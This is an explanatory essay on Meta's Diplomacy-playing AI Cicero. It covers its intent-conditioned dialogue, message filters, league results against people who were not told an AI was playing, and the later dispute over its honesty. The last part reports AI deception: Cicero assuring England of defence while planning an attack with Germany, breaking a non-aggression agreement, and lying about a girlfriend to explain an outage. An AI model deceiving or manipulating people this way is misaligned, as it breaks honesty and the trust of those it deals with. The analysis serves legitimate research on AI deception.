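During play, the program always set the rating to 5 so that the model would imitate roughly the top fifth of players. The input could hold 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the program cut off anything longer.

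With x for the rest of the input, z for the intent and y₁, y₂ and so on for the tokens of the real message, training minimised

−Σ log p(yₖ | x, z, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁).

The sum is small when the model gives a high probability to each token the person wrote. If the intent helps predict the message, training will make the model use it. The planner can then change the message by supplying a different intent.

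Without an intent, a model trained on the same conversations will produce messages that sound like Diplomacy but break its rules. Miller's example was a suggestion to convoy a fleet, when only armies can travel by convoy. Giving the model a list of planned orders spares it most of the work of finding legal, sensible moves, because the planner produces only legal orders and has already evaluated them.

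The opening message of a game was difficult because the model had no earlier conversation to continue, and the quality of its messages varied a lot. The researchers inserted two of the example messages that experts had written, as though Cicero had already sent them to other players. In a blind comparison of 121 pairs of messages, people preferred the version with this help 73% of the time.

### How each message got its intent

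The game records contain players' messages and final orders, but not what the players were planning when they wrote each message. The final orders are a poor substitute, because a player may have lied, or may have been sincere and changed the plan later.

The researchers trained another model to predict a pair of players' orders from their conversation. To label a message, they gave this model only the conversation up to that message, so that later changes of plan could not affect the prediction. They also added two invented messages, one from each player to the other, saying "I've entered those orders." For the recipient's orders, the model received only the conversation between the two players, so it predicted what the recipient would do if coordinating with the sender alone.

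Lies needed a different solution. If people often promise one thing and do another, a model trained on their games will learn to predict betrayals after promises, and it will then label sincere-sounding messages with hostile orders. The researchers looked for lies through the complaints that followed them. They gave every turn a lie score, using a dialogue model that had no intents:

L = max over pairs (i, j) of Σ P(i sends m to j at the start of the next turn).

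The sum runs over a list of messages such as "you lied to me last turn," and the probability depends on the turn's conversation and on what the players did afterwards. The score is high when such a complaint would be a natural next message, even if no player actually complained. The researchers removed the 5% of turns with the highest scores from the data for the labelling model.

They measured each change on 194 messages that they had labelled by hand with the orders the messages mentioned.

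| Labelling method | Predictions containing the right orders |
|---|---|
| Basic model | 77% |
| Starting from a model already trained on Diplomacy conversation | 87% |
| Adding the invented agreement messages | 93% |
| Removing the 5% of turns with the highest lie scores | 97% |

The last improvement amounts to about eight messages, so the exact benefit of removing suspected lies is uncertain, but the overall improvement from 77% to 97% is much too large to be chance. The test measures only whether the predicted orders include those mentioned in a message, so the other predicted orders could still be wrong.

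The labels describe what a message proposes rather than what its writer planned to do. If a player wrote "I'll support you into Holland" but attacked instead, the label would normally still list the support. The dialogue model therefore learned to write messages that matched a given plan, even from lying players' messages.

In one position, the researchers gave Cicero, playing England, different intents and compared the messages it wrote. When it planned to convoy an army to Belgium with French and German help, it asked France for support. When it planned to help France take Belgium, it offered France support.

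Meta's researchers also had two expert players judge messages from three versions of the model in 126 situations. The experts were on the research team and had picked situations they found interesting, but they did not know which version had written each message.

| Dialogue model's input | Fits the position | Fits the plan | High quality | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 62% | 76% | 21% | 8.02 |
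| Conversation and position | 84% | 83% | 29% | 7.94 |
| Conversation, position and intent | 87% | 93% | 37% | 7.70 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts human messages, so lower is better. "High quality" means notably better than an average person would write. Knowing the position mostly helped the model avoid false statements about the board, and knowing the intent mostly helped it stick to the plan. Before filtering, even the best version got the position wrong in about one message in eight.

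### Choosing what to talk about

During play, Cicero's part of the intent is the set of orders its planner has just chosen. The researchers had Cicero talk about this real plan, though they could have used a decoy. They believed this choice made Cicero as honest as possible and best able to coordinate.

For the recipient's part, Cicero considers only orders that are likely under two models. One is the planner's prediction of what the recipient will do, and the other is a model trained on the labelled messages to predict which orders people would talk about at that point in the conversation. An order counts as likely if it is at least a tenth as probable as the most probable order. Of the orders that are likely under both models, the program picks the one that gives Cicero the highest expected score.

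Suppose Cicero is Austria and wants to write to Italy about the Italian army in Tyrolia. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Italian order | Planner's prediction | People would discuss it | Austria's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 60% | 40% | 16% |
| Support Vienna to Bohemia | 20% | 30% | 19% |
| Move to Munich | 18% | 2% | 20% |
| Move to Piedmont | 2% | 28% | 21% |

An order needs at least 6% in the planner's column and 4% in the next one. The move to Piedmont would suit Austria best, but Italy is unlikely to make it. The move to Munich is ruled out because people would rarely mention it here, and the dialogue model writes poorly about subjects that were rare in its training. Cicero therefore asks for support into Bohemia.

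The planner's prediction also gives weight to orders that would be good for Italy, to allow for players who care mostly about points. Cicero can therefore suggest a move that helps both sides, even if Italy has not thought of it. If no order passes both tests, Cicero uses the one people would be most likely to discuss.

An intent also covers the turns up to the next movement turn, so that players can discuss what they might do later. These later orders come from the model of what people talk about, not from the planner. This saves time, and the researchers thought careful planning was less important for later turns because the future position is so uncertain.

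### Filtering the messages

Cicero had to send an average of 128 messages per game. The researchers worried that one absurd message could make Cicero lose an ally, and that the model would imitate its own bad messages later in the conversation. Several filters therefore checked each message before Cicero sent it.

To detect nonsense, Meta's researchers trained 16 classifiers to tell messages written by people from messages containing mistakes. They introduced these mistakes themselves, imitating the dialogue model's common errors.

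| How the researchers made the bad examples | Fault |
|---|---|
| Swapping one country or province for another | Wrong names |
| Removing one to three messages from the earlier conversation | Replies that don't follow |
| Hiding half of a message and having a model fill the gaps without seeing the game | Plausible but false details |
| Having a poorly informed model write the whole message | General confusion |
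| Having such a model finish sentences after words like "because" | Bad explanations |
| Refilling messages that contain numbers or words like "can't" | Miscounting and confused negatives |

Cicero dropped a message if any of the classifiers was confident enough that it was nonsense. The researchers set the confidence thresholds using 1,448 messages, 348 of which experts had marked as nonsense. The final thresholds caught 90% of the nonsense but rejected 63% of all the messages, including about 600 of the 1,100 sensible ones. On another 362 messages, the filter caught 83% of the nonsense.

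The dialogue model could replace the many good messages the filter rejected, so losing them mattered less than the risk that the filter would favour short, empty messages, which rarely contain mistakes. On the researchers' test messages, the filter reduced the median length by 7.3%, or by 1.7% among messages of at least 30 characters. In live games, it rejected 53% of the messages the model wrote.

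Another filter checked for messages that contradicted the intent. It calculated how likely Cicero's planned orders were given the conversation so far, then recalculated with the new message added. If Cicero planned to hold in Venice but the message agreed to leave, the probability of holding would be expected to fall. The filter rejected the message if the probability fell by more than about half a percentage point.

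To set this limit, the researchers used 1,013 messages from five games by an early version, of which annotators had marked 20 as contradicting their intents. The filter caught 13 of the 20 (65%) and rejected 24% of the others. With so few examples, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 82%. The 65% may also be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the limit using the same messages. A Diplomacy expert who reviewed five games found that most messages the filter blocked did not clearly contradict the plan, but thought the conversation was better without them.

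This check compares a message with the plan only when the message is written, so it doesn't help if the plan changes afterwards. The filters also missed some contradictions between messages. In a test game, Cicero, playing Austria, suggested that Italy move a unit to Venice, then objected to the move. The Italian player, one of the researchers, had to point out that Cicero had suggested it.

Cicero can also hurt itself by revealing its real plan. If France tells Germany that it is about to attack Burgundy, the German army in Munich can support the defence and the attack fails. The value filter is meant to prevent this. For each of eight possible messages, the planner recalculates what the recipient would probably do after reading it, then estimates how well Cicero's planned orders would do against those moves. A message that gives away the attack on Burgundy gets a low estimate.

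The filter acts only if the estimates for the best and worst of the eight messages differ by at least 0.7 percentage points of final score, or by a factor of at least 1.1. The researchers set these limits so that it would apply about 15% of the time. It then removes the worst three messages and chooses at random from the rest. The researchers didn't have it pick the message with the highest estimate because they were wary of restricting the conversation too much and mainly wanted to prevent the largest blunders. In a test on 127 situations, experts who had a preference favored a message that passed the filter over one that failed it 62% of the time.

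Simpler rules blocked insults, exact repetitions, web addresses and very short messages that might lead to a string of others. They also blocked about 100 words and phrases such as "timezone" and "previous game". People on webDiplomacy often chat about their lives and other games, and Cicero had no facts to base such remarks on.

### Six conversations at once

Cicero also had to decide when to write. The researchers trained a model on human games to predict whether a player would send another message and how long they would wait. The predicted waiting times were not useful in short turns, because the records did not show when turns began and ended, and the model often scheduled messages too close to the deadline. Cicero therefore used the model only to decide whether to write. It sent the message after 15 seconds, or as soon as it had finished planning if that took longer.

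The top 5% of players sent almost two and a half times as many messages per turn as the average player, so imitating the average would also have made Cicero too quiet. The researchers added rules that made it try to write to everyone at the start of each turn in the first two years of the game. After that, it tried to contact any player whose help its plan required, or who was attacking the same opponent.

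The researchers ran a separate copy of Cicero for each recipient, each on its own machine, and used another to update the orders. A single program handling messages one at a time would have been too slow for five-minute turns. It would also have had to start again whenever anybody wrote, so in a busy turn it might never have finished a reply. With separate copies, a message from Italy interrupted only the copy talking to Italy. The copy talking to France carried on with slightly old information, so two copies could briefly be working from different plans.

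### One turn at a time

Cicero reasoned about a conversation only in terms of the orders players would give in the current turn. It could estimate that an offer to England would make an English retreat more likely this autumn, but it did not estimate whether honouring the offer would make England easier to work with next year. Its value function received the position and recent orders but no messages, so a neighbour Cicero had just misled looked the same as one it had treated fairly, unless the orders revealed the difference.

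Miller observed that betrayed players often spend the rest of the game trying to make the betrayer lose, even if this loses them points, and that programs do not learn this from self-play. Cicero's imitation model could detect anger in a neighbour's messages, and the planner would then predict less cooperation. But when Cicero was choosing a move, it could not predict that the move would anger a neighbour.

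A list of orders also leaves out much of what someone might want to say. The researchers considered intents covering other players' moves or the tone of a message, but these were harder to label in human games and harder for the planner to choose. Cicero could ask questions and give reasons because the human messages it imitated did, but the planner could not decide whether a particular question was worth asking.

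## 2022: forty games against people, and what won them

Meta entered Cicero in an online league on webDiplomacy, the site that had supplied its training games. Cicero played 40 games there against 82 people between 19 August and 13 October 2022. Players had five minutes to negotiate in each turn, so a game took less than two hours. Play ended after the game year 1908. Over 72 hours of play, Cicero sent 5,277 messages, about one every 49 seconds.

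### An opponent nobody knew about

Players could not see each other's usernames, and Meta did not tell them that a program was playing. WebDiplomacy has a general notice that it takes part in AI research and that some game modes include AI players, but nothing identified these games. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) explain in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that they kept this secret because they wanted to find out whether Cicero could pass as a person and expected people to treat a known program differently. In Meta's earlier no-press experiments, several players had tried to work out which power was the program so that they could attack it.

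After the experiment, the researchers told all the participants, asked for consent to publish their conversations and offered them a way to get in touch.

Cicero passed as a person. Bakhtin and colleagues found no in-game messages suggesting that a player thought Cicero was a program. After one game, a player wrote in the chat that one of Cicero's accounts might be a bot, but the other players did not pick up on it. Cicero sometimes contradicted its own plans or got the position wrong, which could have given it away. The researchers suspect people overlooked these mistakes because they were short of time and because human players make similar ones.

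The scores also come from games in which the players didn't know a program was taking part. Cicero might have done worse if they had known, since they might have attacked it.

### The scores

Cicero averaged 25.8% of the points, 1.8 times the 14.3% that an average player would score. Meta described Cicero's score as more than double the human score, because its opponents averaged 12.4%. The 14.3% is a better comparison, since the opponents' average follows from Cicero's own score: the other six players must average (100 − 25.8)/6 = 12.4%.

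Forty games is a small sample for a game with such variable results. In simulated games with the same length and scoring, Cicero's average over 280 games had a margin of 1.7 points. If that margin is a standard error, the equivalent for 40 games is about 4.5 points. The difference between 25.8% and 14.3% is about two and a half times that, so luck alone is unlikely to explain it, though Cicero's exact rank is less certain.

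The supplement lists every player's average score in the games with Cicero. Cicero's rank among them depends on how many games a player must have played to be included.

| Players counted | Number, including Cicero | Cicero's rank |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 83 | 10th |
| At least two games | 46 | 4th |
| At least three games | 34 | 3rd |
| At least five games | 19 | 2nd |

Six of the nine people with higher averages had played only once. The strongest evidence against ranking Cicero first is one player's average of 35.1% over 11 games. By the same rough calculation, an average over 11 games has a standard error of more than eight points, so the league results are not enough to show which of the two was better. The list also slightly favours Cicero, because everyone else on it had Cicero as one of their six opponents in every game.

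Cicero won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants, held as part of the league. Each could play up to six games, and the organisers ranked them by the average of their best three. This rule favoured those who played more games, since they could discard their worst results. The eight games had 56 places, an average of fewer than three per participant, and only six participants played at least five. The tournament win therefore adds little to the evidence from all 40 games.

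### What "human-level" means here

In a Reddit question session in December 2022, Meta's researchers said the league had both new players and people who had done well in other tournaments. One of Cicero's opponents, who claimed to have finished ahead of it twice and behind it once, wrote in the same session that skill varied widely but that the league had nobody whom Diplomacy players would put at the top of the game. The player later added that some of the people who had helped design and test the format were pretty good.

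"Human-level" therefore means that Cicero did much better than the average player in a mixed league. This is a weaker claim than can be made for chess and Go programs, which beat every human player. The Conversation's *An AI named Cicero can beat humans in Diplomacy* made the same distinction and put the share of opponents who beat Cicero at around 10%. The supplement's list roughly agrees, since nine of 82 opponents had a higher average score than Cicero, though most of those nine played only one game.

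The five-minute turns probably helped Cicero too. A person who wants to talk to all six opponents has 50 seconds for each, and must also study the board and enter orders. Cicero's separate copies could keep up all six conversations without taking time away from planning. Cicero sent about 130 messages in an average game and received about 160, so this advantage didn't depend on writing more than its opponents.

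Bakhtin and colleagues expected longer negotiations to be harder for Cicero, because players then discuss more detailed and complicated plans. Andrew Goff, a Diplomacy world champion on Meta's team, thought turns of 15 to 30 minutes would be the most intense test, and said they would combine longer messages with quick tactical exchanges. Games played over days would raise another difficulty, since a program that answered within five minutes at any hour would seem strange. Meta has no league results for either format, so Cicero's average score of 25.8% applies only to fast games.

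### Removing parts of Cicero

The league could show how well Cicero played but not which parts of it were responsible. To study this, Brown and colleagues simulated games of one program against six copies of another. Each match consisted of 280 games, with the single program playing each of the seven powers 40 times.

In most of these matches, the six copies were of an imitation agent, which used one model that imitated people to choose its orders and another to decide what to talk about. The researchers ran fewer matches against six copies of Cicero because those matches took much more computing.

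| The single program | Score against six imitation agents | Score against six Ciceros |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| Cicero with a value function learned only from human games | 25.8% | 8.2% |
| Cicero without intents or filters | 35.5% | 14.5% |
| Cicero without nonsense filters | 35.8% | – |
| Cicero without sending messages | 13.7% | – |
| Cicero without sending or considering messages | 10.8% | 10.5% |
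| Cicero sending about four times as many messages | 50.4% | 15.7% |
| Imitation agent | 14.3% | 4.5% |

Planning clearly helped. Cicero scored more than twice as much as an imitation agent against the same opponents, and a lone imitation agent among six Ciceros scored only 4.5%. Part of the gain came from self-play. When the researchers replaced Cicero's value function with one learned only from human games, its score fell by about six percentage points against either group of opponents, which is nearly half the score a program can expect against six equals.

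Cicero also needed to talk to do well against imitation agents. Its score fell from 32.0% to 13.7% when it sent no messages but still read everyone else's. Diplodocus, Meta's strongest no-press program, scored 11.3% in the same silent role. Both scores were below average, so strong moves alone were not enough against agents that exchanged messages.

Cicero played people in the version that, in the table, sends about four times as many messages as the ordinary one. It sent more because it used the 15-second rule for sending messages, which the researchers turned off for the ordinary version to make the comparison with the imitation agent fairer.

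### Why more messages beat better messages

Cicero's score against imitation agents rose by more than three points when its intents and filters were removed. The rise is small enough to be luck, but one would expect a fall. Expert ratings had shown that intents kept Cicero's messages closer to its plan, so removing both the intents and the filters should have made the messages worse.

This is because the program sent many more messages without the nonsense filter. Scores against imitation agents rose almost exactly in line with the number of messages a program sent, regardless of their content.

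| Program | No messages | Usual number | About four times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero | 13.7% | 32.0% | 50.4% |
| Imitation agent | 1.1% | 14.3% | 23.6% |

The imitation agents had learned from human games in which people write many friendly messages to the players they intend to work with. As with Russia's thank-you message, they had learned the pattern without its cause, so a player who had done nothing to earn their cooperation could still get it by sending many friendly messages.

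Talking helped much less against six Ciceros. Sending more messages raised the score by only 1.4 points, about the margin of error. This makes sense because Cicero's planner gives less weight to friendly words. But removing the intents made no difference against the Ciceros either, so the games against both groups left it unclear whether it mattered that messages were sensible.

Brown and colleagues concluded that games against imitation agents may not reliably show whether a change to the dialogue is an improvement. People probably respond to friendliness more than Cicero does, but they also notice proposals that make no sense, and may choose another ally. Only games against people could measure how much this hurts Cicero's results. In the question session, Meta's researchers called control through intents critical to the project, but they had no scores from human experiments to support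 this.

In the tests, planning with a value function from self-play helped against both kinds of opponent, so it probably helped against people. Cicero would probably have done much worse if it had sent no messages, since people are also reluctant to work with a silent neighbour. How much it gained from the quality of its messages is unknown.

### Support from other players

The league games provide some more direct evidence about conversation. The researchers counted coordinated supports, meaning cases where a player supported another player's move, or received such support, and the move took place. For the same positions, they also worked out what Cicero would have ordered before any talking that turn, and what Diplodocus would have ordered.

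| Whose orders | Supports given to other players, per game | Decisive supports, per game | Coordinated supports, per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero | 6.9 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Cicero before talking | 5.8 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Diplodocus | 7.4 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Human players | 6.9 | 1.7 | 3.5 |

Diplodocus gave the most support but wasted more of it, as one would expect from a program that ignores conversation.

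Cicero's orders became better coordinated during a turn's conversation, with coordinated supports rising from 2.1 to 2.6 per game. The true effect of talking may be larger. For example, Cicero might plan from the start to move from Vienna to Bohemia, then persuade Italy to support the move. The researchers probably used Italy's actual order in both counts, so this support would count as coordinated even before the conversation. Talking in earlier turns may also have shaped Cicero's initial plans.

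The human players averaged 3.5 coordinated supports per game, about a third more than Cicero. Since Cicero scored twice as much, it must have gained its advantage in some other way. Better planning is the obvious candidate. Non-aggression agreements, which a count of supports leaves out, could also have helped. If Cicero persuaded two neighbours to keep their armies away from its border, it could win centres elsewhere without any help.

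Bakhtin and colleagues give an example of persuasion from a test game against a member of the team. Cicero, playing France, wanted to keep Tunis, which Turkey also wanted. Turkey refused to give it up and said the other targets were impossible. Cicero then listed the fleet moves that would let Turkey take Rome, and Turkey agreed that these were good ideas. The researchers chose this example because it went well, so it shows that Cicero's messages could persuade a player but not how often they did.

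### The first reactions

Noam Brown, one of Cicero's lead researchers, began the project in 2019 and expected it to take ten years, he said in *AI learns the art of Diplomacy* (2022), a news article that the USC Institute for Creative Technologies reposted. In the same article, Yoram Bachrach, who had worked on Diplomacy at DeepMind, called the results spectacular.

Jonathan Gratch, who studies negotiation programs at the University of Southern California, was impressed but doubted that the dialogue had contributed much. He pointed out that experts had found about 10% of Cicero's messages inconsistent with its plan or the position. Those messages had not yet been filtered, so players would have received fewer bad ones. Cicero did poorly in simulated games when it was silent, which suggests that sending messages helped. But it may have gained much more from keeping in touch with everybody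 than from what it said.

Gratch also thought that people should know when they are talking to an AI and that the AI should not lie to them. The league did not meet the first condition, and people soon disagreed about whether Cicero met the second.

On LessWrong, a forum where many members write about risks from AI, one commenter in *Meta AI announces Cicero* took the result as a small sign that small language models could do more than expected, and wondered whether playing Diplomacy at an expert level might not need much backstabbing. The lone imitation agent could also hold a conversation but had no planner, and its 4.5% score is evidence against giving the language models most of the credit. The league results did not include a count of broken promises. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues later examined the question about backstabbing by studying rematches in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*.

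Gary Marcus, a scientist and entrepreneur, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, also thought that the way Cicero was built mattered more than the size of its model. The two had long argued that AI needs more than large neural networks. Writing in *Communications of the ACM* in 2022, they were impressed that Meta had got so many parts to work together. They attributed Cicero's success to a structure that experts had designed by hand, with special training data for each part, and did not think it justified simply building larger models.

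Cicero scored 32.0% and an imitation agent scored 14.3%, which supports their case for the planner. Their case is weaker for the intents and filters, which also took a great deal of work, because removing them did not lower the score in any simulated match. The value function also complicates their case, because it was worth about six points and Cicero learned it from self-play, which needs relatively little human design once the method exists.

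Marcus and Davis also doubted that Cicero could be adapted to other tasks. A program like AlphaZero, which learned Go entirely from self-play, could learn to play on a larger board with little extra work. If Diplomacy's rules changed, Cicero would need people to play thousands of games under the new rules before it could learn how they talked about them. Marcus and Davis thought humans might still outperform Cicero in Diplomacy games with longer turns.

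In Screenshot's *Meta's new AI can deceive and beat humans*, Goff emphasised that Cicero never softens its approach or starts looking for revenge, as many people do. This fits the planner's design, which leaves revenge out when choosing orders. The 25.8% average is consistent with his view that this helped Cicero win, but no experiment tested a version that did take revenge.

Not taking revenge can also be a weakness, because fear of revenge makes people hesitate to attack. A commenter in *Facebook AI attains human-level in Diplomacy*, a thread on the Sufficient Velocity forum, argued that anonymity let Cicero benefit from this fear without having to retaliate. The commenter also thought that Cicero did not seem to keep track of who had lied to it, so a player who knew it was a program might repeatedly offer the same false support. Cicero's imitation model did receive earlier messages and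 recent orders, so it may have detected some repeated lies. The league could not show how serious the weakness was, because none of the 82 people knew they were playing against a program.

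## 2022 to 2024: the dispute over whether Cicero was honest

In 2022 Meta's researchers described Cicero as mostly honest with the people it played. A year later a group of critics searched the published conversations from its games and called it "an expert liar". The two groups disagreed about some of the facts and about whether a player who makes a promise sincerely and drops it three minutes later has been honest.

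### Meta's claims

In the closing discussion of the Cicero paper, published in *Science*, Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that dishonesty is common in Diplomacy, but that they had reached human level by controlling Cicero's dialogue "to be largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners." Mike Lewis, one of the project's lead researchers, went further on Twitter, writing that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab". He added that its messages matched the actions it planned at the time, and that it sometimes changed its mind. Meta's announcement (2022) described Cicero's language model as "informing other players of its plans".

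These statements depend on the intent, the list of planned orders that guides the dialogue model. Bakhtin and colleagues defined a message's intent as the orders that its sender and recipient would most likely give, in the current turn and several later ones, if nobody sent another message. A message that fits its intent is therefore honest about what Cicero would do if the conversation ended with that message. In a real game, someone usually sends another message, and the plan may then change.

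Meta had some evidence for honesty in this limited sense. Diplomacy experts judged that 93% of the dialogue model's messages fitted the plan, and the filters then removed some of the others. But Bakhtin and colleagues did not compare Cicero's promises with its later orders. They also conceded, directly after the claim about honesty, that Cicero occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans.

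### The charges

Peter Park, a postdoctoral fellow at MIT, told Courthouse News that the sentence in *Science* had struck him as "suspiciously rosy and overconfident" because betraying an ally at the right moment is an advantage in Diplomacy and Cicero had finished in the top 10%. He began a critique of Meta's claim with colleagues from the Center for AI Safety, and it grew into a general survey of deception by AI systems.

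*AI Deception*, a survey by Park, Goldstein and colleagues released as a preprint in August 2023, set two conditions for an honest commitment. The player must mean the commitment when making it and then act on it. Park and colleagues looked through the transcripts Meta had released and reported that Cicero had violated both conditions.

Park and colleagues' main example comes from game 438141, in which Cicero played France. Cicero and Germany decided to invade the North Sea, off England's east coast. Cicero then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded the North Sea. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack and that England thought France was supporting him. Park and colleagues called this premeditated deception, arguing that Cicero could not simply have changed its mind, because it made the alliance with England only after planning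 with Germany to betray England.

In the same game, Cicero agreed with England on a demilitarised zone, then quickly proposed to Germany that they attack England. Park and colleagues counted this as a betrayal and added a case that Haydn Belfield had posted on Twitter in 2022. In that case, Cicero was playing Austria and broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia by attacking. When the Russian player asked why, Cicero answered that it had expected Russia to take "the guaranteed gains in Turkey" and then betray Austria.

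In their last example, Meta's computers went down for ten minutes during a game. When a player later asked Cicero where it had been, it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Emily Dinan, another of Cicero's lead researchers, had published the exchange because she found it funny. Park and colleagues called the reply a bald-faced lie that may have made the player trust Cicero more by making it seem like a person with a girlfriend.

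Park, Goldstein and colleagues concluded that Cicero "systematically betrayed its allies" when an alliance no longer helped it win. They also accused Meta of persuading the editors and reviewers of *Science* to publish a falsehood that Meta's own data did not support. The published version of their paper, *AI deception* (2024), appeared in *Patterns* in May 2024 and brought the dispute to the newspapers. Park told Courthouse News that Cicero had learned to be "a master of deception". Science Media Centre Spain's *Study claims current AI systems are already capable of tricking and manipulating* (2024) described Cicero as a program that wins by playing dirty.

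### Meta's reply

In a statement reported by FinTech Weekly, a Meta spokesperson called Cicero "purely a research project" and said that its models were trained only to play Diplomacy. The spokesperson said Meta had shared its results so that others could check them and build on them responsibly, and had no plans to use the research. In the quoted remarks, the spokesperson neither defended the sentence in *Science* nor disputed any of the examples.

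Bakhtin and colleagues at Meta had already discussed manipulation in the supplement to their paper, acknowledging that a conversational program might learn to nudge people towards its own objective. They thought Cicero could do this only with plans in a board game, but that someone could use the same technique to teach a person a skill or cheat them out of money. They called for more research on safeguards before anyone deployed such systems.

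An academic quoted in the same FinTech Weekly report argued that honesty and helpfulness can conflict, and that deceit can sometimes be desirable in an AI system. Meta called Cicero "largely honest and helpful", but in a game with private conversations, it could not be fully open with everybody and also useful to each of them. If Germany wanted help with a surprise attack on England, for example, a helpful ally would at least have to keep the plan from England.

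### The price of breaking a promise

Cicero remade its plan whenever a new message arrived, and about ten arrived in an average turn, so by the deadline it might have changed its plan several times since making a promise in the first minute.

Suppose Cicero is France and has promised England to stay out of the English Channel. For each set of orders, the planner takes the expected final score and subtracts a small penalty if people would be unlikely to give those orders after the same conversation. In this invented example, keeping the promise has an expected score of 0.200, and people would do it with probability 0.5. Entering the Channel has an expected score of 0.215, but people would do it with probability 0.01.

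| France's orders | Expected score | Anchor probability | 0.003 × log of probability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the promise | 0.200 | 0.5 | −0.002 | 0.198 |
| Enter the Channel | 0.215 | 0.01 | −0.014 | 0.201 |

Cicero enters the Channel. In general, with u for the expected score and τ for the anchor probability, it breaks the promise whenever

u(break) − u(keep) > 0.003 × log(τ(keep) / τ(break)).

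Here the right-hand side is 0.003 × log 50, or about 0.012, so a gain of more than 1.2 percentage points of final score is enough.

A single supply centre is usually worth much more than that. If France has six centres and the other players have 6, 6, 5, 5, 4 and 2, sum-of-squares scoring gives France 20.2% of the points. Taking one centre from a player with five would raise France's share to 26.9% if the game ended there. The promise therefore protects England only when attacking would gain France less than about a sixth of a centre. To outweigh the gain of a whole centre, keeping the promise would have to be about five billion times as likely as breaking it.

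The promise raises the gain needed to justify entering the Channel. For example, before the conversation, people in France's position might stay out 30% of the time and enter 5% of the time, and a gain of 0.5 points would justify entering. If the promise changes these figures to 50% and 1%, the required gain rises by about 0.6 points. In the supplement, Bakhtin and colleagues described this as a preference for consistency with the dialogue when several actions have similar predicted values.

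The planner's short list gives a little more protection, because it may leave out orders that people would almost never give after such a conversation. But people do break promises in Diplomacy, and the imitation model learned from their games, so a profitable betrayal will often remain on the list.

Meta's researchers chose the value 0.003, which made the penalty for breaking a promise small, rather than having Cicero learn it. If they had set it at 0.03, Cicero would have needed a gain of nearly 12 points to enter the Channel. But the planner had no separate term for keeping promises. The penalty applied to every unusual order, whether or not the player had promised anything, so a higher value would also have stopped Cicero from making good moves that people tend to miss.

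### From a sincere promise to a stab

Cicero can make a promise that matches its plan and still break it by the end of the turn. Suppose entering the Channel is worth only 0.205 at first. Its total is then 0.191, below the 0.198 for staying out, so Cicero plans to stay out and tells England so. A minute later, Germany offers to attack England from the other side. The planner now expects England to be busy elsewhere, so the value of entering rises to 0.215. Cicero changes its orders to enter the Channel without withdrawing its promise to England.

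Nothing in the design that Bakhtin and colleagues described made Cicero correct the promise. The model that decided whether to message a player received the conversation and the board position but not Cicero's plan, so a change of plan did not by itself prompt a message. The researchers added rules for starting conversations, but none covered a player whom Cicero had just decided to attack.

If Cicero writes to England again, the value filter becomes important. Suppose two of the eight possible messages hint at the attack, and either hint would lead England to defend the Channel, reducing Cicero's expected score from 0.215 to 0.190. That loss is large enough for the filter to discard both messages, and England may receive a friendly remark about Norway instead.

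The supplement defends this practice by comparing it with rock-paper-scissors, where nobody should announce that they are about to play rock. But withholding a plan is different from giving a false one. *Improving the Scalability of the Magnitude-Based Deceptive Path-Planning Using Subgoal Graphs*, a paper on programs that choose misleading routes, calls hiding key information "denial" and presenting misleading information "deception". The value filter was meant for denial, but if one of the eight messages happened to reassure England falsely, the filter would tend to keep it, because reassuring England would make the attack more likely to work.

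The intent filter was supposed to catch that message, since a promise to stay out contradicts a plan to enter, but it missed about a third of such contradictions in the researchers' test. About 760 of the 1,013 test messages would pass the filter, and seven of those, nearly one in a hundred, contradicted the plan. At that rate, Cicero would have sent about one such message per league game and nearly fifty across all 40 games. This estimate is rough because it rests on twenty contradictions by an early version. It suggests that a large majority of Cicero's messages matched its current plan, but that several dozen probably did not.

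The dialogue model also had the least training data for hostile plans. Bakhtin and colleagues pointed out that people who are about to attack seldom tell the victim, so few training messages had an attack on the recipient as their intent. The model therefore had few examples to imitate when it was given such a plan during a game.

The planner did not cover agreements about future turns, because the orders for those turns came from the model of what people usually discuss. When Cicero wrote "I'll support you next year" or agreed to keep a province empty from now on, the message was something a person might plausibly say in that position, but the planner had not decided to do it. Lewis's statement that messages matched current plans is therefore weaker for these agreements, on which alliances depend.

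Another problem was that separate copies of Cicero wrote to different players and could briefly work from different plans. Cicero could then reassure England after agreeing with Germany to attack.

### The North Sea messages

In each of Park and colleagues' cases, Cicero might have planned to deceive, it might have changed its plan, or its dialogue model might have written something unconnected to any plan.

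Random error is an unlikely explanation for the messages in the North Sea case, because they make too much sense. The dialogue model's input included Cicero's conversations with all six opponents, so when it wrote to Germany it could draw on what Cicero had told England. Its remark that England thought France was supporting him was correct.

The possibility that Cicero changed its plan is harder to dismiss than Park and colleagues allowed. They argued that Cicero must have intended to betray England all along, because it planned the betrayal before it made the alliance. But Cicero made a new plan every half minute, so it could have intended to attack England with Germany, then to defend England, then to attack again. The order of the messages shows that Cicero had a hostile plan at the start, but not which plan it had when it wrote to England. Still, it would be quite a coincidence if both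 changes of plan happened to suit whoever Cicero was writing to.

Such a coincidence is less surprising because the intent for each of Cicero's messages covered only the sender and the recipient. Suppose the invasion needed only a German fleet, while France's own units were busy elsewhere. The intent for the message to England would then include no attack, and the intent filter, which checked only Cicero's own orders, would have no basis for rejecting a friendly assurance. Cicero could encourage both sides without any part of the program comparing the two conversations.

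Park and colleagues describe what Cicero wrote but not what France, England and Germany then ordered, which would help to settle the matter. If France supported England's fleet after all, it misled Germany. If it supported the German attack, it broke its promise to England. If it did neither, it failed England and may also have let Germany down. The game record they cite includes France's conversations with England, Germany and Russia but not those with Austria, Italy and Turkey, perhaps because those players did not agree to publication. A message from one of them could also have changed France's plan.

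Even the orders would not show what Cicero planned when it wrote to England; that would require the intent behind each message. If the intent included an attack on England, the assurance contradicted the plan and the filters let the message through. If it included a defence of England, the assurance was sincere and Cicero changed its plan afterwards.

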